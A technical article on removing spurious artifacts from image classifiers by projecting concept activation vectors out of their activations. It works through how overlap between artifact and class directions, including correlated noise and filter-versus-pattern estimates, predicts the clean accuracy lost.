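# How the overlap between artifact and class directions predicts the accuracy lost when an artifact is projected out

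## Artifacts, concept vectors and projection

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, learns to sort pictures into classes from labeled examples. Training favors any feature that separates the classes in those examples, even one that has nothing to do with the task. A feature that correlates with a label but should not count as evidence for it is called an artifact. Reliance on artifacts is known as shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. One way to correct a trained classifier is to find the direction in its internal activations that encodes the artifact and remove all variation along it. If that direction overlaps with the directions that distinguish the classes, the correction also removes valid evidence.

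The standard example comes from ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. Some show a colorful band-aid beside the lesion. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) report in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that these band-aids occur only in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, the ordinary benign mole. They fine-tuned VGG-16, a widely used image network, on the collection and reached 82.15% accuracy on a held-out tenth of it. Heatmaps of the pixels that drove the predictions showed that the network used the band-aids as evidence for the mole class. It may therefore classify a melanoma photographed next to a band-aid as benign.

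Researchers are interested in editing the trained network because the obvious alternative, deleting the band-aid pictures and retraining, requires the whole training set and another training run. It also discards good photographs of moles.

### Activations, directions and concept vectors

We can split the network at a chosen layer into a feature extractor followed by a head. The feature extractor turns an image x into a list of numbers a(x), called the image's activation, and the head turns that list into class scores. In a late layer, the list typically has several hundred entries, and we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

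A direction in this space is an arrow of length 1. The dot product of an activation a and a direction v, written vᵀa, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because v has length 1, the dot product equals the component of a along v, which is how far a extends in that direction. Dividing the dot product of any two arrows by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Moving an activation along one direction leaves its component along an orthogonal direction unchanged. Below, "overlap" means the cosine between the artifact's direction and a class direction.

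A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction from the activations of examples without a concept to the activations of examples with it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the band-aid as its opening illustration. To compute the band-aid's CAV, we run lesion photographs with and without a band-aid through the feature extractor, then take either the weights of a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations or the difference between the group means. These two methods may give quite different directions. The artifact vector v is the artifact's CAV scaled to length 1.

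A CAV may encode more than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that a vector called "striped" may encode both striped and red if the example images happened to be both. They define a CAV as entangled with a second concept when every image showing that concept has a larger dot product with the CAV than every image lacking it. Because overlap is a matter of degree, a vector can carry a fair amount of class evidence without meeting this strict condition.

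Anders and colleagues tested the band-aid vector by adding it to the activations of ISIC2019 images at a late convolutional layer. The mean probability of "nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, while the mean probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. So the vector does push the head toward predicting a mole. But a vector that encoded the texture of real moles would do the same, so this test can't tell the artifact from the class.

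### Projecting the artifact out

The correction that Anders and colleagues built on such vectors is Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. It inserts one fixed step between the feature extractor and the head:

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here z is the reference point, the mean activation of artifact-free examples, and a − z is the image's displacement from that mean. The product vᵀ(a − z) is the component of this displacement along the artifact vector v. Multiplying it by v gives a vector, which the formula subtracts. Every image then has the same component along v as z. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, derive the formula as the smallest change that achieves this, so nothing orthogonal to v changes.

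Suppose a layer outputs only three numbers, and that v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and z = (1, 3, 4). An image of a melanoma next to a band-aid produces a = (5, 5, 3).

- The displacement a − z is (4, 2, −1).
- Its component along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 4, so the image lies 4 units further along the band-aid direction than the average image without a band-aid.
- Four times v is (2.4, 3.2, 0), and subtracting that from a gives h(a) = (2.6, 1.8, 3).

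The projection has reduced the component along v from 7 to 3, the same as that of z. Suppose the head's margin for "nevus" over "melanoma" is the first number minus the third. Before the projection, the margin was 5 − 3 = 2, so the network predicted "nevus", a dangerous error. Afterwards it is 2.6 − 3 = −0.4, and the network predicts "melanoma".

P-ClArC's main attraction is that it changes no weights in the network and needs no training beyond estimating v and z. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this is also a limitation, because the head does not adapt to what is left once the artifact is suppressed. The choice of z also matters. In their two-dimensional demonstration, taking z from the clean examples of the affected class leaves their scores unchanged but puts the decision boundary somewhat too close to that class. Averaging over all the class's examples, with and without the artifact,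 moves the boundary back toward the middle.

### What the projection assumes

Bareeva and colleagues describe two assumptions behind P-ClArC. One is that adding the artifact to an image moves the image's activation along v. If this fails, the projection removes variation along the wrong direction and the artifact's signal still reaches the head.

The other assumption is that the network encodes all other concepts in directions orthogonal to v. Artifact-free images then all have the same component along v as z, so the term vᵀ(a − z) is zero for each of them and the projection leaves them unchanged. Anders and colleagues call this a "strong assumption", and it rarely holds in measurements on trained networks.

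When it fails, the projection harms images that never had the artifact. In the three-number layer, suppose a clean photograph of a mole has a = (3, 4, 2). The head's margin for "nevus" is 3 − 2 = 1, so the mole is classified correctly. But this mole happens to lie 2 units further along v than the average clean image, perhaps because its color or texture shares some of the same activations. The projection subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (1.8, 2.4, 2). The margin is now −0.2, and the network misclassifies the mole as a melanoma. The same step that corrected the prediction for the melanoma with the band-aid has caused an error on a healthy mole. This loss of legitimate class evidence is called collateral damage.

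Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with horses and zebras. Suppose a network has learned to recognize horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles tend to have striped poles, so the "hurdle" direction overlaps with the "stripes" direction, and projecting out the hurdle also removes much of the stripe signal. A zebra with no hurdle nearby still has a large component along the hurdle vector because of its stripes. The projection reduces that component to the average, which leaves a representation much like a horse's. This happens because the directions overlap and because a feature that is spurious for horses is the right evidence for zebras. The example shows why a correction aimed at one class can hurt another, but it isn't an experiment, and their measurements concern synthetic birds and skin lesions.

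Bareeva and colleagues also built a small three-dimensional dataset where the damage can be worked out by hand. Class 1 centers on (0, 8, 0) and Class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur only in Class 1, in clusters around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). Measured from the clean center of Class 1, the artifacts lie in the directions (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8). The difference between these directions lies along the second axis, on which the class centers are 7 units apart, so removing both directions erases that axis completely. When they applied P-ClArC to this data, many Class 2 points crossed the decision boundary of a network that had classified them correctly.

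Their own remedy is to project only under a condition, for instance when the network predicts "horse" or when a separate detector finds the artifact. This leaves most zebra images unaffected. But it doesn't change the overlap, so an image that triggers the correction still loses whatever valid evidence lies along v.

### Retraining the head instead

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the activations alone and change the head. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty:

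L(x) = (g · v)²

Here g is the gradient of the head's output with respect to the activation, which lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Its dot product with v is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along the artifact vector. Squaring the dot product makes the penalty the same whether the artifact pushes the output up or down. Fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary classification error plus a multiple of this penalty. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes through the training data and froze every layer up to the cut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if these layers aren't frozen, the network may re-encode the artifact in a direction that v no longer matches.

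The penalty can also apply to a single class. In the zebra case, one could penalize only the "horse" score for depending on stripes, so that the "zebra" score can still depend on them. The basic form of P-ClArC can't target a single class because it changes the activation before any class score is computed.

Plain projection and RR-ClArC both aim for a head that no longer responds to movement along v. Projection leaves the head's weighting of the remaining directions unchanged, while RR-ClArC's fine-tuning can give more weight to valid evidence in those directions and so compensate for some of the evidence lost along v. One would therefore expect overlap to predict the damage from a plain projection more closely than the damage from RR-ClArC.

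### Clean and attacked accuracy

Accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor measure of whether a model has unlearned an artifact. Such a set contains band-aids in the same lopsided proportion as the training data, so relying on them raises the model's accuracy. Anders and colleagues note that successful unlearning should lower this accuracy.

Researchers usually measure accuracy on two test sets. The clean set contains images without the artifact. The attacked set (also called biased or poisoned) has the artifact inserted into every image, whatever its class, so the artifact carries no information about the label. A network that relies on the artifact does well on clean images and badly on attacked ones. A correction should raise attacked accuracy, and any accompanying drop in clean accuracy is the usual measure of collateral damage.

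In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019 and trained a ResNet-18, another common image network. The model scored 0.84 on clean images and 0.54 on attacked ones. RR-ClArC, with a CAV taken from the difference of group means, raised the attacked score by 19 points to 0.73 but lowered the clean score by 8 points to 0.76.

For the same architecture, correcting for the real band-aid lowered the clean score from 0.84 to 0.83 and left the attacked score at 0.79. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the band-aid's small influence on that network, and they add that their automatic method of cutting band-aids out of some photographs and pasting them into others is error-prone. The band-aid is a good example for explaining the problem, but an inserted timestamp gives a much stronger signal for measuring the trade-off.

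Plain projection can cost a good deal more than fine-tuning. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared corrections on ResNet-50 networks with three inserted artifacts:

| Images and artifact | Clean accuracy, P-ClArC | Clean accuracy, RR-ClArC | Clean accuracy, P-ClArC under a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black microscope circle | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
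| Endoscopy, timestamp | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, raised brightness | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

They conclude that all the methods maintain high accuracy on clean images. That is hard to reconcile with the endoscopy row, where applying the projection to every image gave a clean accuracy 14 points lower than applying it only to images that met the condition.

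## How much class signal a projection removes at a given angle

For a linear head, we can calculate exactly how much class signal a projection removes. Unless we cite a source, we derived the relations below for idealized heads and data rather than finding them by experiment, and we calculated the figures in the examples.

A linear head computes its margin for class 1 over class 0 as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a fixed offset b:

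m(a) = wᵀa + b

The weights form the readout direction w, along which the margin rises fastest. Putting the projected activation h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z) into this formula and subtracting the original margin gives the change in an image's score:

m(h(a)) − m(a) = −(wᵀv)(vᵀ(a − z))

The factor wᵀv is the change in the head's margin per unit moved along the artifact vector, and vᵀ(a − z) is how far the image lies from the reference point along that vector. In the three-number layer from the earlier example, w is (1, 0, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so wᵀv is 0.6. The clean mole lay 2 units beyond the reference point, so the projection lowers its margin by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, from 1 to −0.2, as before.

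The projection therefore damages predictions on clean images only if the head is sensitive to v (wᵀv ≠ 0) and clean images vary along v. Bareeva and colleagues found such variation in ISIC2019, where clean photographs with pale skin or white patches lay far along the vector for a "reflection" artifact. The variation alone doesn't establish damage, because a head with wᵀv = 0 would give those photographs the same scores before and after the projection.

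If several nonlinear layers follow the cut, the head has no single w. The gradient g of the margin at a given activation can replace w, but the formula is then only an approximation for small displacements. The RR-ClArC penalty, (g · v)², is the square of the first factor in this approximation, whereas P-ClArC acts on the second factor.

The formula also covers images that contain the artifact. Suppose a head uses only the first of two numbers, w = (1, 0), and the artifact actually moves activations along (0, 1), so it has no effect on the margin. Projecting out a wrong estimate of v, such as (0.6, 0.8), makes the margin depend on the artifact, and adding one unit of artifact now changes the margin by −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48.

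Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version of this result for text classifiers. In their example, a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender becomes unfair after one projection along a slanted gender direction.

### From the score change to the squared cosine

To get from single images to classes, let d be the class-mean difference, from the mean clean activation of class 0 to that of class 1. The gap between the two classes' average margins is wᵀd. The projection reduces it by

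(wᵀv)(vᵀd)

The reference point has dropped out, because it shifts both classes' margins by the same amount. Dividing by wᵀd gives the share of the gap that the projection removes, which depends only on angles:

share lost = cos(w, v) × cos(v, d) / cos(w, d)

If w is parallel to d, the projection removes a share cos²θ of the gap, where θ is the angle between v and d. The best linear head meets this condition when the noise is equally large in all directions and uncorrelated. Small overlaps remove a smaller share of the gap than the cosine suggests. A cosine of 0.3 removes 9%, 0.6 removes 36% and 0.9 removes 81%. The cosine is squared because the projection removes only the part of d that lies along v, and only part of what it removes lies along w.

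Reversing v changes the sign of both wᵀv and vᵀd, so their product stays the same. Projecting out a direction whose cosine with d is −0.6 therefore removes as much class signal as projecting out one whose cosine is 0.6. The sign shows which class the artifact resembles, but an analyst who looks only for large positive overlaps will miss the large negative ones.

The rule applies to d, the difference between two class means, but Bareeva and colleagues report cosines with individual class means. In one network trained on ten classes of synthetic birds, a single artifact vector had cosines between −0.80 and 0.90 with the ten class means. Suppose two class means have the same length and both have a cosine of 0.8 with v. Then they extend equally far along v, so d is orthogonal to v and the projection doesn't narrow the gap between them. Ten classes form 45 pairs, each with its own d and w, so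 projecting out one artifact vector can severely reduce accuracy on some pairs without affecting others.

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) define an index that is close to the cos² rule. They take the direction between the average activations with and without an attribute, and divide the variance of the class means along it by their variance along the direction in which they vary most. For two classes, this ratio is the squared cosine of the angle between the attribute direction and the class-mean difference. They warn that a high value does not prove that the classifier uses the attribute. In the terms used here, the index depends on d and v but not on w.

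The distinction matters whenever w and d point in different directions. If cos(w, v) and cos(v, d) have opposite signs while wᵀd is positive, the share lost is negative and the projection widens the average gap. Accuracy may still not improve, because it also depends on how widely the images scatter around their class means.

### A worked example with two classes

In a simple example, a layer outputs two numbers. Clean images of class 0 center on (−2, 0) and those of class 1 on (2, 0). Both numbers have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. The head predicts class 1 when the first number is positive, so w = (1, 0), parallel to d. It errs only when noise moves an image more than 2 standard deviations toward the other class, which gives a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

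Projecting out an artifact vector v = (cos θ, sin θ), with the reference point midway between the classes at (0, 0), reduces class 1's average margin from 2 to 2 − 2cos²θ = 2sin²θ. It also reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the margin from 1 to sin θ, because part of the noise lay along v. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the average margin to this standard deviation, which is now 2 sin θ. At a cosine of 0.6, the head loses 36% of its average margin, but the ratio falls only from 2 to 1.6.

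The table compares this with a reference point at the mean of class 0. The head stays fixed throughout.

| Cosine of v with d | Average margin gap lost | Accuracy, z midway | Accuracy, z at class 0's mean | Accuracy on class 1 alone, z at class 0's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 94.5% | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80.8% | 50.1% | 0.2% |

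When z is in the middle of its range, a cosine of 0.3 between the artifact and class directions lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, which would be hard to detect on a test set of a few hundred images. Most of the accuracy loss occurs at high cosines.

### The effect of the reference point

The two accuracy columns differ even though the projection removes the same share of the gap in both. Replacing the reference point z with another point z′ adds the same constant to every image's margin:

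(wᵀv)(vᵀ(z′ − z))

In the example, moving the reference point to the mean of class 0 lowers every margin by 2cos²θ, which is 1.62 at a cosine of 0.9. Class 1's average margin after the projection is 0.38, so this shift moves the average class 1 image to −1.24, on the wrong side of the boundary. Class 0 accuracy doesn't fall, because its images move further from the boundary, and overall accuracy is about 50%.

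Refitting b alone on clean images of both classes would undo the constant shift and raise accuracy from 50.1% to 80.8%. No choice of b could recover the remaining 17 points, because the projection has removed the class evidence they depended on. When clean accuracy collapses after a projection, it is therefore worth checking the offset before attributing the loss to the angle.

The shift matters in practice because people often take the artifact-free examples from the class in which the artifact occurs. Bareeva and colleagues used clean birds of class 0 in a two-class set of synthetic birds, and after the projection the model classified many clean birds of class 1 as class 0. A reference set that contains both classes in unequal proportions has a milder effect. If 80% of the reference images in the worked example belong to class 0, accuracy at a cosine of 0.6 is 92.0% on a balanced test set,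 between the 94.5% and 87.6% in the table.

A related method, A-ClArC, sets every image's component along v to the artifact's value instead of the clean value. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that the projected images then all tend to fall into the class that the model associates with the artifact.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) is a method for erasing a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. For its projection, the paper derives the offset that minimizes the average squared change in the activations, which is a different criterion from accuracy. This offset leaves the overall mean of the activations unchanged, which corresponds to putting the reference point at that mean. The mean is the midpoint in the worked example if the classes are equally common, but lies closer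 to the larger class if they are not.

### Wide margins

A high cosine can go with only a small loss of accuracy when the classes are far apart. Suppose the class means in the example are at ±6 instead of ±2, with the same noise. At a cosine of 0.9 and with z midway, the projection still removes 81% of the average gap, but accuracy falls by less than half a point, from practically 100% to 99.6%, because the remaining fifth of the gap is enough to separate the classes. On the harder task, with means at ±2, the same overlap with d lowers accuracy by 17 points.

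Wide margins don't help if the reference point z is badly placed. With z at the mean of class 0 and the class means at ±M, the average margin of class 1 after the projection is M(1 − 2cos²θ). This is negative whenever the cosine exceeds about 0.71, however large M is. Above that threshold, increasing M moves the whole class further onto the wrong side.

### Zero cosine and correlated noise

So far, we have assumed that the noise is the same in every direction. Real activations are correlated, so removing a vector orthogonal to d can still reduce accuracy.

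Let the class direction d be (1, 0), so only the first number differs between the classes on average, and let the artifact direction v be (0, 1). Their cosine is zero. Now let the noise in the two numbers have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The second number alone carries no information about the class, but it can be used to predict much of the noise in the first. A good head therefore subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first, which cancels most of that noise. Projecting out v removes the second number, so the head can no longer make this correction.

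We can measure the loss by the drop in squared separability, which is the squared distance between the class means along the head's readout direction divided by the variance of the noise along it. The best linear head has a squared separability of 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26 before the projection and 1 afterwards, a loss of 81% even after retraining. With equally common classes, its accuracy falls from 87.4% to 69.1%.

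Statisticians call the second number a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines a suppressor as a variable that has no statistical association with the target but is related to one that does. In one of its examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the age to interpret the reading. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in images. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model might estimate the lighting from the background and adjust for it when recognizing an object. The raised brightness that Pahde and colleagues inserted into chest X-rays could plausibly be both an artifact and a suppressor, in which case removing it would reduce accuracy at any cosine with d.

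Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze the same two-number arrangement. They show that the best possible classifier gives the suppressor a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated. They also calculate how much the squared error grows when that weight is set to zero. Projecting out the second axis has the same effect on the head, apart from the offset. With a correlation of 0.9 and unit noise, their formula gives an increase of 0.45. They aim to criticize methods that rate the suppressor as important although it carries no class information, but the increase in error also matters to anyone planning to project the suppressor out.

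The score-change formula does account for this case. The best head is w = (1, −0.9), so wᵀv is −0.9, and clean images vary along v. Projecting out v therefore changes individual margins a lot, even though it leaves the average gap intact because vᵀd is zero. All of the lost accuracy comes from noise that the head can no longer cancel. An analyst who measured v's overlap with w as well as with d would find a cosine of −0.67 with w and have reason to suspect a loss of accuracy.

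### The squared cosine after whitening

A more general rule covers both kinds of damage. Let Σ be the noise covariance, which is the covariance matrix of clean activations within a class, and assume it is the same for both classes. Whitening multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the noise unit variance in every direction. The class-mean difference d becomes Σ^(−1/2)d, and the artifact vector v becomes Σ^(−1/2)v.

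In these new coordinates, the squared separability of the best linear head is simply the squared length of the whitened d. After the projection, all activations have the same component along v, so a retrained head can use only directions orthogonal to the whitened v. What remains is the part of the whitened d in those directions. The share of squared separability lost is therefore the squared cosine between the two whitened vectors:

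(dᵀΣ⁻¹v)² / [(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)]

The cosine is the whitened overlap with d. It equals the ordinary cosine if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in all directions. For d = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), its square is 0.81, the squared correlation calculated above.

A projection at right angles in the original coordinates is generally slanted after whitening, but this doesn't affect predictions if a linear head is then retrained without regularization, that is, without a penalty on large weights. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that, after such retraining, two projections that remove the same directions give identical predictions, even if they move the activations to different places. They add that this equivalence generally fails if the head stays fixed or is retrained with regularization.

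The best linear head before the projection has w proportional to Σ⁻¹d, so the formula's numerator is proportional to (wᵀv)². The whitened overlap is therefore zero exactly when w is orthogonal to v. If that head is kept fixed after the projection, the whitened overlap gives a lower limit on the loss, since a fixed head can't do better than a retrained one.

The ordinary cosine can badly overestimate or underestimate the accuracy lost. In the following table, d is still (1, 0) and the noise correlation is still 0.9, so accuracy before the projection is 87.4% in every row.

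| Artifact vector v | Cosine with d | Ordinary cosine squared | Squared separability lost | Accuracy of retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0% | 81% | 69.1% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 36% | 11% | 86.1% |
| (0.67, 0.74) | 0.67 | 45% | 0% | 87.4% |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 36% | 93% | 61.5% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

Two vectors in this table have the same cosine of 0.6 with d, but removing (0.6, 0.8) lowers accuracy by about one point, while removing (0.6, −0.8) lowers it by 26. The vector (0.6, 0.8) lies close to the direction in which the two numbers rise and fall together, where most of the noise is, so removing it deletes much of the noise along with the signal. The vector (0.6, −0.8) lies close to the low-noise direction, so removing it deletes a small but easily detected difference between the classes that the head had relied on.

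The last row doesn't depend on the noise. Removing d itself makes the class means equal, and Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives a much older example of the same effect, with larger contrasts. It places two classes at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and compares using both variables with using only one. Dropping a variable is the same as projecting out its axis v, which has a cosine of 0.71 with d. With equal noise in all directions, this halves the squared separability. The paper then changes the noise to have a standard deviation of √2 along the line between the class centers and 0.1 across it. By the whitened formula, dropping a variable now removes only 0.5% of the squared separability. If we swap the two spreads, the loss is 99.5%, although the angle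 between v and d is still 45 degrees.

Holstege and colleagues likewise note that two sets of directions that are orthogonal before whitening may not be orthogonal afterwards, and that their method depends on orthogonality after whitening. They whiten with the covariance of all activations, which includes the differences between classes. For two classes with a shared noise covariance, the overlap is zero under the total covariance exactly when it is zero under the noise covariance. Otherwise, the overlap is smaller under the total covariance unless the vectors are parallel, so it doesn't directly give the share of squared separability lost.

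The whitened overlap is the same whichever whitening method is used, because any two full whitening transforms of the same covariance differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves angles. Clark and colleagues did find that the choice of method affected how well importance heatmaps matched the truly relevant pixels.

Estimating Σ is harder than estimating d. For a layer with 512 numbers, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and with fewer than about 500 images, some directions have no measured variance. The formula divides by the variance, so small errors in it can dominate the result. Clark and colleagues handle near-zero variances in their own data by adding a small amount to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. This stabilizes the calculation, but it pulls the result closer to the ordinary cosine as the added amount grows.

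### Several artifact vectors

A data set may contain several artifacts. Put their vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Bareeva and colleagues derive the projection that gives every activation the same components along all of them as the reference point:

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The inverse in the middle corrects for overlap among the artifact vectors, so that the projection doesn't subtract shared variation twice. The projection removes everything in the subspace these vectors span, which consists of all sums of their multiples. For a head with w parallel to d, the share of the average gap lost is still the squared cosine of an angle, now the one between d and the nearest direction in that subspace.

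If the artifact vectors are orthogonal to one another, the share of the class gap removed by projecting them all out is the sum of their squared cosines with the class direction d. Five such vectors with a cosine of 0.3 each remove 45% of the gap, although each removes only 9% by itself. If the vectors aren't orthogonal, the sum can differ from the true share. For two nearly identical vectors with cosines of 0.6, the sum is 72%, but the true share may be barely above 36%.

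The sum of squared cosines can also be too low. In the three-dimensional data set of Bareeva and colleagues, the class centers differ by d = (6, −7, 1). The cosines of d with the two artifact directions, (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8), are 0.19 and 0.64, and their squares add up to 44%. But removing both directions also erases the second axis, where most of the difference between the classes lies. The cosine between d and the subspace is 0.78, so a head parallel to d would lose 60% of its average gap, not the 44% found by checking the artifact vectors one at a time.

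With correlated noise and a retrained head, the same rule applies after whitening. The share of squared separability lost is the squared cosine between the whitened d and the subspace spanned by the whitened artifact vectors:

dᵀΣ⁻¹V(VᵀΣ⁻¹V)⁻¹VᵀΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Projecting out an additional vector can never lower the share of class signal removed. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for a method that repeatedly trains a classifier to detect a concept and projects out its weights. As long as each step finds a new direction along which the activations vary, they get shorter, and enough steps can erase them entirely.

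A measured overlap can be judged against the overlap expected by chance. In a space with n dimensions, k randomly chosen directions capture on average a share k/n of the squared length of any fixed vector. In a layer with 512 dimensions, projecting out ten random directions would therefore remove about 2% of the average gap for a head parallel to d. Projecting out one would remove about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.04. A cosine of 0.3 is about seven times that chance value, although it reduces accuracy only slightly in the worked example.

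## Filter-based and pattern-based concept vectors

We treated the artifact vector v as known in the calculations above. In practice, we have to estimate it from examples, so the measured overlap depends partly on whether we use a classifier's weights or a difference of group means.

### Two regressions in opposite directions

Both estimators use the activations aᵢ of n images and a label tᵢ that is 1 if image i contains the artifact and 0 if it doesn't.

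A filter-based CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation. If the classifier is a ridge regression, the weights h and an offset b minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ − hᵀaᵢ − b)² + λ‖h‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The most common classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Logistic regression and the lasso are alternatives. These methods measure error differently, but they all fit the weights that best separate the groups.

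A pattern-based CAV reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label. Here h and b minimize

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − tᵢh − b‖²

and the solution is h = cov(a, t)/var(t). With a yes-or-no label, this is simply the mean activation of the images with the artifact minus the mean activation of those without it. There is no λ to tune. Each entry of h comes from a separate regression for one of the layer's numbers, so correlations between the noise in different numbers don't affect it. A filter's entries all depend on one another, and those correlations matter a great deal.

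Pahde and colleagues use "distractor" for any variation that is unrelated to the concept but influences a filter's weights. A distractor can be random noise or a real feature of the image. If the concept is a band-aid, the color of the surrounding skin is a distractor.

### How a filter acquires class overlap

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and an artifact adds 1 to the first. The class means differ only in the second number, by d = (0, 1), so the artifact is orthogonal to the class signal. Within each class, the noise in the two numbers has standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. We estimate the artifact vector from images of a single class, half of them with the artifact, so that class differences can't affect the estimate through the labels.

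The pattern is (1, 0), the artifact's true direction, and its cosine with d is 0.

The filter, by contrast, is proportional to (1, −0.9), because the best linear classifier cancels correlated noise by subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first, as the best head did in the earlier example. Scaled to length 1, the filter is (0.74, −0.67). Its cosine with d is therefore −0.67, and this overlap comes entirely from the estimator.

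Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described the relation between the two vectors in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), because brain researchers were reading classifier weights as maps of where a signal arises. The pattern is the covariance matrix of the activations times the filter. In the example, multiplying the noise covariance by the filter (1, −0.9) gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 for the first number and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the second. The result, (0.19, 0), has the same direction as the pattern.

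A least-squares filter with no penalty is h = C⁻¹cov(a, t), where C is the covariance of all the activations a, and t is the label. Multiplying h by C therefore gives cov(a, t), which is the pattern up to scale. For any other linear classifier, Ch is the covariance between the activations and the classifier's output, so it matches the pattern only to the extent that the output tracks the label.

In large networks, the pattern can closely match the difference of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) computes the filter, the pattern (covariance times filter) and the difference of means for 150 linear classifiers trained on the activations of two language models. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means is 0.99. The median cosine between the filter and the pattern is only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.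 The filter also changes more than the pattern when the classifier is retrained on a different part of the data.

The table shows the effect of projecting out each vector in the two-number example. Before projection, the best linear classifier detects the artifact with 87.4% accuracy, and the best linear head separates the classes equally well.

| | Pattern (1, 0) | Filter (0.74, −0.67) |
|---|---|---|
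| Cosine with the artifact's true direction | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cosine with d | 0 | −0.67 |
| Average class gap lost, head parallel to d | 0% | 45% |
| Accuracy of detecting the artifact afterwards | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| Class accuracy of a retrained head | 69.1% | 60.6% |

Here the filter removes less of the artifact and more of the class signal than the pattern does. Removing the pattern also lowers a retrained head's accuracy by 18 points, because the first number acts as a suppressor variable.

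Increasing the ridge penalty λ turns the filter toward the pattern, and their directions coincide in the limit. In the example, the ridge filter is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9), so its cosine with d goes from −0.67 with no penalty to −0.41 at λ = 1 and −0.09 at λ = 9. Two analysts who use the same images and classifier type can therefore report quite different overlaps just because they chose different penalties.

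### Simulated data with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues tested both estimators on simulated two-dimensional activations in which the concept always points along (1, 0).

In one test, they added noise along a slanted line at an angle τ. They prove that, among filters with the same response to the concept, the one with the least noise in its output is proportional to

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

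where σ² is the variance of the remaining noise. At τ = 45° and σ² = 1/18, this is (1, −0.9), the filter from the example above. They also prove that logistic regression favors this vector over the true direction on average, as does an SVM that allows no errors, given enough data. The pattern stays on the concept direction at every angle.

In another test, they multiplied the first number by 1,000. This multiplies the pattern's first entry and divides the first entry of a logistic regression's weights by the same factor. A filter of (1, 0.05), whose cosine with the concept is almost 1, becomes (0.001, 0.05), whose cosine is 0.02. Rescaling all activations to a common range before fitting helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step. Even with rescaling, patterns remained closer than filters to the true direction on their image networks.

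The same problem appeared in a simulation with 1,024-dimensional activations, which had a concept in one dimension, slanted noise, and distractors in 100 other dimensions. The pattern again stayed close to the concept direction, but the SVM's weights did not.

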